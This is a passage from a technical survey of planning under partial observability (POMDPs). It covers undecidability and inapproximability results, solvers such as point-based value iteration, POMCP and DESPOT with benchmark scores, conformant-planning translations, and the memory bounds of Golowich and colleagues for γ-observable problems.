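Nearly every reading ends without a verdict, so the plan must repeat the record many times. The automaton accepts once it declares a copy correct, and rejects if it declares ten copies incorrect first. If the machine halts, a correct record exists, and the chance of ten "incorrect" verdicts before the first "correct" one is 1/2¹⁰, or less than 0.001. With enough copies, the plan succeeds with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every record contains an error, and every plan fails with probability at least 0.99.

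The best achievable chance is therefore either above 0.99 or at most 0.01, and no algorithm can always determine which, so even a rough estimate cannot be computed in general. Rote's survey explains how to push the two cases as close to 1 and 0 as desired. Madani and colleagues show that approximating the best score is also undecidable under the other scoring rules without discounting. *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (2026) cites the result for planners that receive no observations and are judged on their long-run performance.

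### The price is a very long plan

The gap requires enormously long plans. According to Rote's survey, a successful plan must repeat the record of an m-step run about 5 × 4^(m²) times, which is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ times for a run of only ten steps. A planner that could never carry out such a plan would lose nothing by ignoring it, and limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable again. Condon and Lipton's result overcomes the objection about tiny differences in probability, but the theorem still depends on plans of unlimited length.

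Another proof clearly shows the exchange between probability and length. In 2010, Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj found a way to turn a slight advantage into near-certainty, and Fijalkow gives a short version. Suppose some word w succeeds with probability x. A new automaton tosses a fair coin to go left or right, and the plan then repeats w many times. The automaton stays in the round only as long as w keeps succeeding on the left, or keeps failing on the right. Otherwise it returns to the start for another round. A round that lasts to the end counts as a win on the left and a loss on the right.

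After n repetitions, the odds of a win against a loss are (x/(1 − x))ⁿ to 1. If x is 0.51 and n is 200, the odds are about 3,000 to 1, but fewer than one round in 10⁵⁸ lasts to the end, so the plan again has to be immensely long. If no word succeeds with probability above 1/2, the left side never has an advantage, and no plan for the new automaton succeeds with probability above 1/2 either. So no algorithm can distinguish problems in which the chance of success can come arbitrarily close to 1 from problems in which it is at most 1/2.

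Rote uses this method to create a wide gap between the possible success probabilities of his own small automata. The method turns the six-state variant with four actions into an automaton with 15 states and six actions, whose best chance of success is either arbitrarily close to 1 or below any positive limit chosen in advance.

Gimbert and Oualhadj's result also shows how narrow the decidable case is. An algorithm can decide whether some plan is certain to succeed, but no algorithm can decide whether plans can come arbitrarily close to certainty.

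### What discounting changes

With discounting, a planner can ignore the distant future at a known cost. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), and the rewards after step N can contribute at most a fraction γᴺ of it. For γ = 0.95, that fraction falls below 1% at step 90:

0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099.

A planner can therefore find the best policy for 90 steps, act arbitrarily afterwards, and lose less than 1% of the maximum total. It can reduce the error by planning further ahead. Keeping the loss below 1% takes 459 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and about 4,600 for 0.999.

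This makes a near-optimal policy computable, though often not in practice. The planner still has to solve a problem with a fixed number of steps, which is PSPACE-complete. A planner that went through every sequence of actions and observations in a 90-step tiger problem would have to check about 5 × 10⁶⁹ of them, although that problem has a much simpler solution.

The discounted problem is undecidable even though a computer can approximate its value as closely as we like, because the theorem concerns the exact question of whether the best value exceeds a number c. If the best value is 10.3 and c is 10, a good enough approximation answers the question. But if the best value is exactly 10, every approximation leaves open the possibility that it is slightly more or less, so the computer can refine its estimate forever without reaching an answer. This happens only when the best value equals c,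 so for discounted rewards the objection about tiny differences is right.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) proves similar results for a harder model, in which the planner does not know the probabilities exactly and wants a policy that does well in the worst case. There too, an algorithm can approximate the discounted value to any precision by ignoring everything after a certain number of steps. It can also confirm that the value exceeds c whenever this is true, but the proof provides no way to confirm that the value is at most c.

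Summaries of the theorem often leave out this distinction. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), for instance, calls the infinite-horizon discounted problem "undecidable in general". That is correct for exact answers, but a reader could easily take it to mean that near-optimal policies cannot be computed either.

Discounting also changes the planning objective. A discount factor of 0.95 is equivalent to a 5% chance, at every step, that the process ends and no more rewards follow. This is appropriate when there is a real reason to prefer early rewards. If success after a thousand steps is worth as much as success after one, the cut-off at step 90 could exclude all the rewards that matter.

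### Problems that remain decidable

The theorem rules out a single algorithm for all planning problems, so researchers have looked for classes of problems that exclude the hard cases. Fijalkow calls an undecidability result "merely an invitation to refine the model", and lists several classes of automata for which at least some of the questions become decidable. Some related questions are easy for all automata. For example, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether two automata accept every word with the same probability. This means it can verify that two systems give every plan the same chance of success, although no algorithm can decide in general whether a good plan exists.

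Lipton asked in 2009 whether the problem would become decidable if the order of the actions made no difference. With enough actions, it is still undecidable.

A more successful approach limits how long the planner can remain uncertain. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) study "weakly revealing" problems, in which the planner is sure to learn the exact state again and again, whatever it does. They also define a stricter version. A typical example is a system that occasionally resets to a known state and signals when it does.

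Belly and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether some policy achieves an objective with probability 1. The objective can cover the whole infinite future, such as visiting a certain state infinitely often or avoiding it from some point on. Such objectives make the problem harder than deciding whether a policy can reach a goal with certainty, and undecidable in general. Their algorithm ignores the probabilities and tracks only the set of states that are still possible, which leaves a finite, fully observable problem.

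Keeping only the set of possible states generally loses too much information, because a state can remain possible while its probability shrinks towards zero. In a revealing problem, uncertainty cannot build up without limit, because each time the planner learns the state, the set has one member and the probabilities add nothing. Belly and colleagues prove that the simplified problem then gives exact answers for a range of objectives. Which objectives these are depends on how revealing the problem is.

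The planner may still have to wait a long time to learn the exact state. The paper proves that from any belief the planner can reach, it has some chance of doing so within 2ⁿ − 1 steps, where n is the number of states. For 20 states, that is about a million steps. Some examples in the paper need nearly that long, so the bound cannot be much lower. The paper conjectures that revealing problems are common in practice, but leaves the question to later work. On a revealing version of the tiger problem, its algorithm outperformed three standard learning programs, though these had trained for only 10,000 steps with default settings.

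Later work also studies goals other than success with probability 1. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximating the best long-run average reward is EXP-complete for revealing problems. This task is undecidable in general, but an algorithm exists for revealing problems, although none can solve every instance in polynomial time.

Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, found another class of problems for which an algorithm can approximate, to any precision, the best chance of reaching a goal. In these problems, the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once a planner knows the state, it can keep track of it from then on. If it starts out uncertain, the number of possible states never grows, as is also the case when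 all actions are deterministic.

The class includes a version of the tiger problem in which listening gives unreliable information, the tiger stays where it is, and the problem ends when the planner opens a door. The class also includes problems in which the planner sees the state perfectly but has only a probability for each set of rules that might govern the world. Rote's seven-state system is at the opposite extreme, because every action can lead from any state to any other and the planner never observes anything.

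## 2001–2026: no general guarantee of near-optimal plans, and solvers that often find good ones

If the best policy is too hard to find, a planner might settle for one that is nearly as good. In work first published in 2001, Lusena and colleagues found that fast methods mostly cannot guarantee such a policy. The guarantee they considered is that the policy earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible expected reward, where rewards are never negative and ε is the same for every problem. For example, the policy must earn at least 90% of the best expected reward when ε = 0.1, but only 1% when ε = 0.99.

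For planners that may use their whole history, no polynomial-time method can give even the 1% guarantee for all POMDPs unless P equals PSPACE. For simpler kinds of policy, the condition is that P equals NP:

| What the planner sees | What the policy may depend on | Steps | A fast method with a guarantee exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of the state | latest observation | limited | only if P = NP |
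| part of the state | latest observation and time | limited | only if P = NP |
| part of the state | whole history | limited | only if P = PSPACE |
| part of the state | latest observation | unlimited | only if P = NP |
| part of the state | latest observation and time | unlimited | never; no algorithm of any speed exists |
| nothing | time | limited | only if P = NP |

The "never" applies to long-run average reward and follows from the undecidability theorem of Madani and colleagues. The theorem in the whole-history row concerns the best achievable value, because a policy that depends on the whole history can be too long to write out in polynomial time.

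Lusena and colleagues also considered planners that see the whole state. When the problem is written out in explicit tables, these planners can find the best policy quickly, so they don't need to approximate it. When the problem is stated compactly, no fast method can always come within a fixed number of points of the best score, whether or not P equals PSPACE. The proof uses rewards so large that writing one down takes exponentially many digits, so it is less relevant to ordinary problems than their other results.

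### Widening the gap between success and failure

The simplest proof concerns a planner that reacts only to its latest observation. Lusena and colleagues use the process described earlier, which goes through a logical formula clause by clause while the planner gives a value for each variable, and change only the rewards. For ε = 0.9, the planner gets 20 points if its answers satisfy the formula and 1 point if they don't. If the formula can be satisfied, the best policy earns 20, so a method with the guarantee must return a policy that earns at least 2. That policy must earn 20, since every policy earns either 1 or 20. If the formula can't be satisfied, every policy earns 1. We can therefore tell from the returned policy's score whether the formula can be satisfied. The same proof works for any weaker guarantee if the 20-point reward is made large enough.

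Even a policy that is no worse than average is hard to find. Suppose success is worth 1 point and failure nothing. If some policy satisfies the formula, the average score over all policies is above zero, so only policies that succeed score at least the average.

The proof needs a different construction for a planner without observations. In the 1987 proof, the process checks one clause at random, so a plan that violates one clause out of ten still succeeds 90% of the time. Lusena and colleagues chain 100 copies of the process together and reward the planner only if it passes them all. A plan that satisfies the formula always passes, while any other plan for a ten-clause formula passes with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is less than 0.00003.

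### Making the planner report what it saw

Chaining copies is not enough when the policy may use the whole history, because a false formula may fail for only one in a billion combinations of coin tosses, and no reasonable number of copies would reveal it. Lusena and colleagues start instead from a theorem Adi Shamir published in 1992, which implies that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be turned into a game against coin tosses. A good player almost always wins this game if the answer is yes and almost never wins if it is no.

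The process must then find out whether the final values satisfy the formula. It can't store them all, because with explicit tables that would take 2ⁿ states for n variables. It can't rely on checking a single clause either, since a losing assignment may violate only one. So the process makes the planner remember the values and report them, and secretly checks one of them. Each round has three stages:

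1. The process picks one variable and a value for it at random, and remembers only this pair. The planner doesn't see it.
2. The planner and the coin set the variables in turn, and the planner sees every value. If the secret variable gets a different value from the remembered one, the round ends without a reward.
3. The process goes through the formula and asks the planner for the value of each variable again. If the planner's answer for the secret variable differs from the remembered value, the whole game ends. Otherwise the planner gets 2 points if its answers satisfy the formula.

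Half of all rounds end at the second stage, so an honest planner that nearly always wins earns about 1 point per round. A planner that has lost can lie at the third stage to make the formula look satisfied. But it has to lie about at least one variable, which has at least a 1 in n chance of being the secret one. Lying therefore earns at most 2n points in total, however many rounds there are.

With ten variables, 203 rounds and a game that gives the wrong result less than once in 1,024 times, the best policy earns more than 202 points if the answer is yes and at most about 20.2 if it is no. A method that always achieved at least a tenth of the best value could therefore be used to determine the answer. Golowich and colleagues later used this wide-gap reduction for their result on nearly optimal controllers.

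A different guarantee, such as coming within 5 points of the best score, is in general no easier to provide, because multiplying every reward by a large number makes 5 points negligible. This argument fails if rewards have a fixed ceiling, as a probability of success does. Lusena and colleagues mention an earlier positive result for such problems when only a few states share each observation.

They wrote that plans can be obtained "efficiently or with quality guarantees, but rarely both." They also noted that the theorems leave open the possibility that a fast method may do well on many POMDPs, and they expected that methods already in use did. They advised against looking for both guarantees at once and argued that testing may be the most suitable way to judge a fast method.

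### Planning for a few beliefs

Exact algorithms became impractical well before they reached the worst case. They represent the value of each policy tree as a linear function of the belief and keep the functions that form the upper edge. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) explains how fast the number of functions can grow. If there are L functions for a given number of steps, one more step can produce up to |A| × L^|Ω|. In the tiger problem, with 3 actions and 2 observations, the limit rises from 3 to 27, then to 2,187 and then to about 14 million. Most of these functions are useless, but identifying the useful ones is also intractable. Hauskrecht concluded that exact methods worked in practice only on very simple problems.

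Finding the best function for one belief is much easier. For each action and each possible observation, the algorithm works out the next belief and finds which existing function is highest there. It combines these into one new function per action and keeps the best. Sondik knew this in 1971. In 2003, Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun used it to build a practical solver called point-based value iteration, which chooses a limited set of beliefs and repeats this calculation only for them. With 500 beliefs, there are never more than 500 functions. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* reports that an update takes quadratic time, compared with exponential time for an exact one.

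The resulting policy also covers beliefs outside the chosen set. Each function gives the value of a policy tree that the planner can execute, so the planner can evaluate all the functions at its current belief and follow the tree with the highest value. That tree may be worse than the optimal one, by an amount that depends on how well the chosen beliefs cover the ones the planner will encounter.

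The tiger problem shows how few beliefs can matter. A planner that only listens can reach infinitely many beliefs, but one that follows the optimal policy reaches only five, because it soon opens a door. The five beliefs correspond to these probabilities that the tiger is on the left: 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97.

*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) introduced a solver of the same name that looks for beliefs of this kind, which a planner would meet if it acted optimally. These beliefs depend on the optimal policy, which the solver has yet to find. *Accelerating Point-Based POMDP Algorithms through Successive Approximations of the Optimal Reachable Space* (Hsu, Lee and Rong), an earlier report on the same solver, addresses this by improving the policy and the set of beliefs in turn. In simulated robot tasks such as grasping, exploration and tracking a target, SARSOP substantially outperformed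 one of the fastest earlier solvers on most of the problems.

### One decision by POMCP

Point-based solvers prepare a policy in advance. A planner can also wait until it has to act and then plan only for its current belief. POMCP, the method Silver and Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010), does this by simulating many possible futures. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward, so it doesn't use a table of probabilities.

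POMCP represents the belief by a collection of sample states, called particles. If 60% of the particles place a robot in the left corridor, the planner gives that corridor a probability of 0.6. To choose an action, it builds a tree of possible histories by repeating four steps:

1. It picks a particle at random and treats it as the true state.
2. It simulates actions from there. At each history h that is already in the tree, it picks the action a with the highest value of V(ha) + c√(log N(h) / N(ha)). Here V(ha) is the average total reward so far after taking a, while N(h) and N(ha) count how often the simulations have reached h and taken a there.
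3. When the simulation leaves the tree, it adds one new history to the tree and continues with a simple default rule, such as random actions, until later rewards no longer matter.
4. It adds the total reward to the averages along the path.

The square root in the second step is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. Without it, one unlucky simulation could make the planner abandon a good action forever.

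Silver and Veness illustrate a decision with a problem that has 50 states, two actions and two observations. After nine simulations, the planner has tried the second action six times, with an average total of 2, and the first action three times, with a lower average. It therefore takes the second action in the real world and receives the second observation.

Three of the nine simulations had included this action and observation, which left them in states 27, 36 and 44. These three states become the new belief. The planner discards the rest of the tree, since those histories can no longer happen, but keeps the results for this one. Two of the three simulations had continued with one action and earned 4 and 6, and the third had continued with the other action and earned −1.

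The constant c determines which action the search tries next. With c = 10, the action with the average of 5 scores 5 + 7.4 = 12.4 and the other scores −1 + 10.5 = 9.5, so the search tries the action with the higher average again. With c = 20, the scores are 19.8 and 20.0, so the search tries the other action a second time.

A real decision uses far more simulations, often hundreds of thousands per second. Even so, after many steps few particles may still match everything the planner has observed. Silver and Veness then add altered copies of existing particles. In their version of Pac-Man, for instance, they move a ghost or two to a random place and keep the result if it matches the latest observation.

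If the belief is correct, the averages provably converge to the true optimal values as the number of simulations grows. This is consistent with the hardness theorems because convergence can take an extremely long time.

### Ten positions on a bridge

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) uses a small problem to show how long. A person stands at one end of a dark bridge with ten positions, slightly unsure of the exact starting point. Each step loses 1 point, except the last, which loses none and completes the crossing. Calling for rescue is possible at any time and loses 20 points, plus 1 for every position already crossed. The person observes nothing on the way.

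The best plan is to keep walking, which scores −7.40 after discounting. There are fewer than 3¹¹ (about 177,000) plans of up to ten steps, so a computer can try them all. POMCP, given one second for each decision and a default rule of calling for rescue immediately, called for rescue at the start and scored −20.

Every short simulation makes walking look worse than calling at once, and the benefit appears only if the search simulates walking almost the whole way. Calling at once has a penalty of 20. Walking one step and then calling has a penalty of 1 + 0.95 × 21 = 20.95, and walking two steps first raises it to about 21.8. Ye and colleagues found that a larger bonus for rarely tried actions did not really solve the problem. They also cite a proof that POMCP's search rule can, in the worst case, take time that grows like a tower of exponentials.

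Despite this, *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes POMCP as widely adopted. *POrTAL* (2025), which combines part of POMCP's tree search with a planner for robots, identifies a weakness similar to the one in the bridge example. When a task takes many steps, few simulations reach a reward, so the search needs a very large number of simulations.

### Planning for a fixed set of scenarios

DESPOT, which the same group first published in 2013, also searches forward from the present, but it draws all its random numbers in advance. A scenario consists of a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event. In the tiger problem, a scenario might put the tiger on the left and list the numbers 0.31, 0.92 and 0.40. If listening is correct whenever the number is at most 0.85, a planner that listens three times hears the tiger on the left, then the right, then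 the left.

The search tree then needs to include only observations that occur in some scenario. One of the test problems has 5 actions and about 1.5 million possible observations. A full tree for three steps has about 4 × 10²⁰ histories, while a tree for 500 scenarios has about 62,500. DESPOT uses upper and lower estimates of each branch's value to search this smaller tree, so it is less likely than POMCP to abandon a path because its first steps look bad. It found the best plan on the bridge problem.

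A planner that optimises for 500 scenarios may fit chance outcomes in them. Ye and colleagues demonstrate this with a treasure hunt in which each move wrecks the vehicle with probability 1/2, so the best policy is to stay put. A sensor gives unreliable readings of the treasure's value. With two possible readings, about 250 scenarios shared each one, and the planner always stayed. With 50 possible readings, only a handful shared each one, and the planner drove off in about half of the trials because the vehicle happened to survive in too many of those few scenarios. DESPOT counters this by subtracting a penalty for every decision point in a policy, so it chooses a more complicated policy only if the estimated gain outweighs the added penalty. In the treasure hunt, the penalty raised the average score from −6.06 to the optimal 0.

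Ye and colleagues prove a conditional guarantee for this method. If some near-optimal policy is small, the number of scenarios needed grows only a little faster than its size. In the worst case, every good policy is huge and the method may need exponentially many scenarios. The theorem also bounds only the number of scenarios, and even with 500 of them, searching the tree can still take time exponential in the number of steps.

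### Test problems and scores

Ye and colleagues compared four solvers on the same computers. SARSOP planned in advance. The others, including an earlier search method called AEMS2, had one second for each decision. The scores are average total rewards, discounted except in Pocman, and a dash means that the solver ran out of memory or could not run:

| Problem | States | Observations | SARSOP | AEMS2 | POMCP | DESPOT |
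|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Crossing | 10 | 1 | −7.40 | −7.40 | −20.00 | −7.40 |
| Tag | 870 | 30 | −6.03 | −6.41 | −7.14 | −6.23 |
| Laser Tag | 4,830 | about 1.5 million | – | – | −19.58 | −8.45 |
| Rocksample (7, 8) | 12,544 | 3 | 21.47 | 20.89 | 16.80 | 20.93 |
| Rocksample (11, 11) | 247,808 | 3 | 21.56 | – | 18.10 | 21.75 |
| Rocksample (15, 15) | 7,372,800 | 3 | – | – | 12.23 | 18.64 |
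| Pocman | about 10⁵⁶ | 1,024 | – | – | 294 | 318 |

In Tag, a robot chases a target that it can see only when both are in the same square. In Rocksample, a rover on a grid decides which rocks are worth sampling, using a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. The two numbers in a Rocksample problem's name are the width of the grid and the number of rocks.

The table's comparison is not neutral, because Ye and colleagues wrote DESPOT and POMCP's default rules were weaker in some of the problems. In Laser Tag, for example, POMCP's rules lacked the part that avoids walls. Silver and Veness had reported higher POMCP scores on the three Rocksample problems (20.71, 20.01 and 15.32), and Ye and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to differences in settings and machines.

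The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. POMCP fails on a problem with 10 states and does well on one with 10⁵⁶. Rocksample (15, 15) has more than seven million states because there are 225 squares and 2¹⁵ combinations of good and bad rocks. But the rover knows where it is, each reading concerns a single rock, and sampling one rock does not affect the others, so 15 separate probabilities describe its whole belief. A sampling method also never lists the states. It averages the results of simulations, and the accuracy of that average depends on how many simulations it runs and how much their results vary.

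Pocman is Pac-Man with limited senses. The player moves through a 17 × 19 maze with four ghosts, sees a ghost only in a direct line, hears it only within two squares, and smells food only in adjacent squares. In the original experiments, POMCP averaged about 260 points without knowledge of the game and more than 300 with a few hints, such as avoiding directions where a ghost is visible. Running simulations for each possible next move, without building a tree, averaged about 130 points without the hints and 230 with them.

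Hand-written rules therefore help, but they can't explain most of the result. When Ye and colleagues tested the default rules on their own, a simple rule for running away from ghosts scored 81, and DESPOT raised this to 318. Random moves scored −73, and search raised that to as much as 285. In Laser Tag, search barely improved on the default rule that did best on its own, at about −10, while DESPOT got its best result with a rule that scored nearly −20 on its own.

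### Good scores when the optimum is unknown

On the bridge, trying every plan proves that −7.40 is the best possible score. The large problems don't allow this check, so their scores are mostly useful for comparing solvers. Silver and Veness published a score of 15.32 for POMCP on Rocksample (15, 15), which looked excellent because the only other score in their comparison was 7.56, from simulations without a tree. DESPOT later scored 18.64, so POMCP's score was at least 3 points below the optimum, and 18.64 may also be below it.

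POMCP's plan may be even further from optimal in battleship, where the solver fires at ships hidden on a 10 × 10 grid. The problem has about 10¹⁸ states. POMCP sank all the ships more than 50 shots sooner than random fire, which needs about 95 shots on average, so POMCP needed fewer than about 45. The ships occupy at least 14 squares, so the best possible average is between 14 and about 45 shots. Silver and Veness also found that using a search tree improved only slightly on simulations without one, which might mean that both methods were close to the optimum or that both missed the same better strategies.

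A tight enough upper bound can show that a solver's policy is near-optimal for a particular instance, regardless of worst-case hardness results. One such bound is the optimal value of the fully visible problem, since a planner that sees the state can always do at least as well as one that doesn't. A score close to this bound shows that the policy is near-optimal, but a score far below it may reflect either a poor policy or the lack of information. In the tiger problem, a planner that saw the tiger would earn 10 points per round, while the best policy for one that can't see it earns about 4. Even a perfect solver would therefore fall about 6 points short of the bound because it lacks that information.

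High scores on these problems don't contradict any of the worst-case results that Lusena and colleagues proved. They do show that a planner facing a hidden state and a very large number of possibilities can do much better than guess, which people sometimes take the theorems to rule out. Researchers are still studying what the successful cases have in common. In 2007, Hsu, Lee and Rong began to study which properties of the beliefs make approximation easy.

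### Translating conformant problems into classical ones

Conformant planning requires a plan that is guaranteed to succeed, so a solver can't sample a few starting states and ignore the rest. In *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width*, Palacios and Geffner (2009) instead rewrite problems with deterministic actions so that an ordinary classical planner can solve them.

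Suppose a key is in one of two drawers, and a robot without sensors has to end up holding it. Searching a drawer gives the robot the key if it was there. The translation replaces the fact "the robot holds the key" with three facts about what is certain:

- the robot holds the key;
- the robot holds the key if it started in the left drawer;
- the robot holds the key if it started in the right drawer.

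All three facts are certainly false at the start. Searching the left drawer makes the second fact true, and searching the right drawer makes the third true. An extra rule makes the first fact true once the other two are, because the key must have started in one of the drawers. A classical planner can therefore find the plan of searching both drawers without handling a set of possible states.

The number of "if" facts determines whether this is practical. With ten keys, each in one of its own two drawers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible starting states. But whether the robot holds a given key depends only on where that key was, so 20 assumptions are enough, two for each key. If a single goal depended on where all ten keys were, the translation would need an assumption for each of the 1,024 combinations.

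Conformant width measures this difference. It is roughly the largest number of unknown facts about the start that the translation has to consider together for any one goal or condition. It is 1 in the example with separate keys and 10 in the example with the joint goal. Palacios and Geffner show that a complete translation grows exponentially with the width, and that in most standard test problems the width stays bounded as the problems get larger. Their planner T0, which uses the translation, performed best in the conformant part of the 2006 International Planning Competition.

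The earlier version of the method in *Compiling Uncertainty Away* solves only some conformant problems, as the "(Sometimes)" at the end of the paper's subtitle indicates. Even checking that a given conformant plan works can take exponential time, because there may be exponentially many starting states. Simple reasoning by cases is still enough for many problems, such as the one with the drawers. It is not enough for the problems in Rintanen's hardness proof, where whether an action is possible depends on every binary digit of the stored cell's position. For a tape of a million cells, the translation would have to consider 20 unknown digits together and list about a million cases.

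Albore, Palacios and Geffner extended the idea to contingent planning. They translate a partially observable problem into a fully observable one in which some effects are unpredictable, and they define a contingent width that serves the same purpose. If this width is bounded, the translation has polynomial size and loses no solutions. Their planner handled larger test problems than earlier contingent planners. Bounded width removes only the difficulty that comes from the hidden state, so the translated problems can still be as hard as planning with full observability.

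## 2007–2026: how informative sensors make planning easier

In the test problem Tag, a robot chases a target it usually can't see. Tag has 870 states, so a belief consists of 870 probabilities, one for each state. When it appeared in 2003, it was among the largest POMDPs anyone had tried to solve, but two years later a point-based solver found a good policy in less than a minute. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007) tried to explain why this was possible.

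Hsu and colleagues checked a large sample of the beliefs a planner can reach in Tag and found that they vary in at least 860 of the 870 dimensions. They proposed counting how many clearly different beliefs the planner can reach, instead of counting dimensions.

### Counting reachable beliefs

Here, the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it is at most 2. The covering number for a distance δ is the smallest number of beliefs such that every reachable belief is within δ of one of them. In the tiger problem, infinitely many beliefs are reachable, but nearly all are close to certainty, so the covering number for δ = 0.1 is only 5.

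Beliefs that are close together have similar values, so a planner doesn't need to evaluate each one separately. Hsu and colleagues' algorithm searches the tree of possible futures. When it reaches a belief within δ of one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses that value instead of searching further. Discounting limits the depth of the tree, and the covering number limits its width. The running time is roughly proportional to the square of the covering number.

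The covering number partly explains why Tag is manageable. The robot always sees its own position, so it is uncertain only about which of 29 squares the target is in. For δ = 0.1, this lowers the upper bound on the covering number from a number with more than 3,400 digits to one with 76. That is still far too large to explain how solvers handle Tag in under a minute, so they must also benefit from something the bound does not capture.

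Informative sensors lower the covering number because they leave few states possible. Hsu and colleagues also found that very uninformative sensors can lower it, because the beliefs then become smooth and a few numbers describe them. The covering number is also lower for a scout robot on a large open grid, because the order of its moves doesn't affect its belief about its position. Ten moves in four directions allow about a million sequences, but only 286 combinations if order is ignored.

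*Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* found, in tests on several small problems, that the covering number measured difficulty far better than the number of states did.

A planner that acts well usually meets far fewer beliefs than one that acts arbitrarily, but Hsu and colleagues proved that planning can be NP-hard even when those few beliefs have a small covering number. In their example, a target is hidden at a random point of a network, and the searcher should take the shortest route through all the points. Any single route produces only a handful of beliefs, but finding the best one is NP-hard. Given a suitable set of beliefs in advance, a planner can find a good approximation in polynomial time. The hard part is finding that set, and solvers such as SARSOP rely on heuristics to choose it.

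### A condition on the sensors alone

The covering number depends on the sensors and on how the state changes, and it can be difficult to calculate. Golowich and colleagues wanted a condition that concerns only the sensors. They noticed that in the simpler of the 1987 hardness proofs, the one for NP-hardness, the planner receives no information about the state. This suggested that planning might be easier if every observation had to be informative.

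They used a condition that Even-Dar and colleagues had introduced in 2007. Each belief b about the state implies a set of probabilities for the next observation, written Ob. A problem is γ-observable if, for every pair of beliefs b and b′ and at every step,

‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖,

where the double bars stand for the distance defined above. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) A perfect sensor has a γ of 1. If two different beliefs lead to exactly the same observations, γ is 0.

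Suppose there are 100 states, and a sensor reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise. The random reports have the same distribution for every belief, so they cancel out when two beliefs are compared. Exactly half of the difference between the beliefs remains, so γ is 1/2. A single report of "state 17" raises the probability of state 17 from 0.01 to 0.505, and a second one raises it to 0.99 if the state hasn't changed. Golowich and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had settled how hard planning is even with this simple sensor.

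### Why early errors fade

Suppose two planners see the same actions and observations, but one starts with the correct belief and the other starts by considering all states equally likely. Observations can increase the disagreement between them, but actions cannot, because an action changes both beliefs by the same rule.

Suppose there are two states and the sensor is wrong 1% of the time. The first planner is 99.99% sure of state 1, and the second considers both states equally likely. If the sensor reports state 2, the first planner is still 99% sure of state 1, while the second is now 99% sure of state 2. But such a report is rare, since the state is almost certainly 1. The sensor usually reports state 1, which makes the second planner 99% sure of state 1, so the two planners nearly agree.

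On average, observations reduce disagreement. The standard measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which describes how far one set of probabilities is from another. The average divergence after an observation is

KL(b‖b′) − KL(Ob‖Ob′).

The second term measures how much the planners' predictions of the next observation differ. In a γ-observable problem, planners with different beliefs about the state must also predict the next observation differently, so this term is positive and the observation reduces the difference between their beliefs.

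Even-Dar and colleagues had used this argument to show that errors fade, but only slowly. Because errors add up, a planner that acts for H steps needs beliefs accurate to about 1/H², and at the slow rate it would have to remember more than H steps to reach that accuracy. Golowich and colleagues proved that errors fade exponentially. Their proof tracks the square root of the divergence, which falls on average even when the divergence fluctuates around an unchanged average. If a quantity goes from 1 to either 0 or 2 with equal probability, its average stays at 1, but the average of its square root drops to about 0.71. They showed that at each step the divergence either falls on average or fluctuates strongly, so its square root falls on average in both cases.

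### How much memory the planner needs

In an informal statement of the theorem, they put the average distance between the two beliefs after t steps at no more than S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ, where S is the number of states. With 100 states and a γ of 1/2, this falls below 0.01 after 143 steps:

100 × (15/16)¹⁴³ ≈ 0.0098.

The proven rates are much slower. The proof behind this formula shows only that the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ per step, which gives about 190 trillion steps. Another proof in the same paper depends less heavily on γ and gives about 4.5 million steps.

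Real sensors can do much better. Take one that shows the true state with probability γ and otherwise shows nothing. As soon as it shows the state, both planners know it and agree from then on. The average distance after t steps is therefore at most 2(1 − γ)ᵗ. The table gives the number of steps needed to bring the average distance below 0.01 with 100 states:

| γ | Sensor that shows the state or nothing | Informal formula | Better of the two proofs |
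|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 | 143 | about 4.5 million |
| 1/4 | 19 | 2,354 | about 18 million |
| 1/10 | 51 | 92,099 | about 110 million |

The large figures in the last column come from conservative constants in the proof, which has to cover every sensor with the given γ and every way the state can change, so they don't show that any problem needs that much memory. But Golowich and colleagues proved that the memory must sometimes grow in proportion to 1/γ², even when there are only two possible states and the state never changes.

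### Planning with a short window

If old errors fade, the planner can forget old observations. The algorithm calculates the planner's belief from the last L actions and observations, as if the planner had known nothing before them. It then treats each possible window of L steps as a state of an ordinary, fully observable problem. It works backwards from the final step and stores the best action for every window.

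With A actions and O possible observations there are (OA)ᴸ windows. Golowich and colleagues prove that L needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so the running time is at most about

H × (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

where ε is the permitted loss in total reward and C is a constant. For a fixed γ, this is quasipolynomial: the exponent grows, but only as fast as a logarithm. Every earlier method with a comparable guarantee took exponential time or put strong restrictions on the problem.

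The guarantee is still far from practical. With three actions and 100 possible observations, there are about 2 × 10³⁵⁴ possible windows of 143 steps. Even for the sensor that shows either the state or nothing, where eight steps are enough for an error of 0.01, there are about 7 × 10¹⁹.

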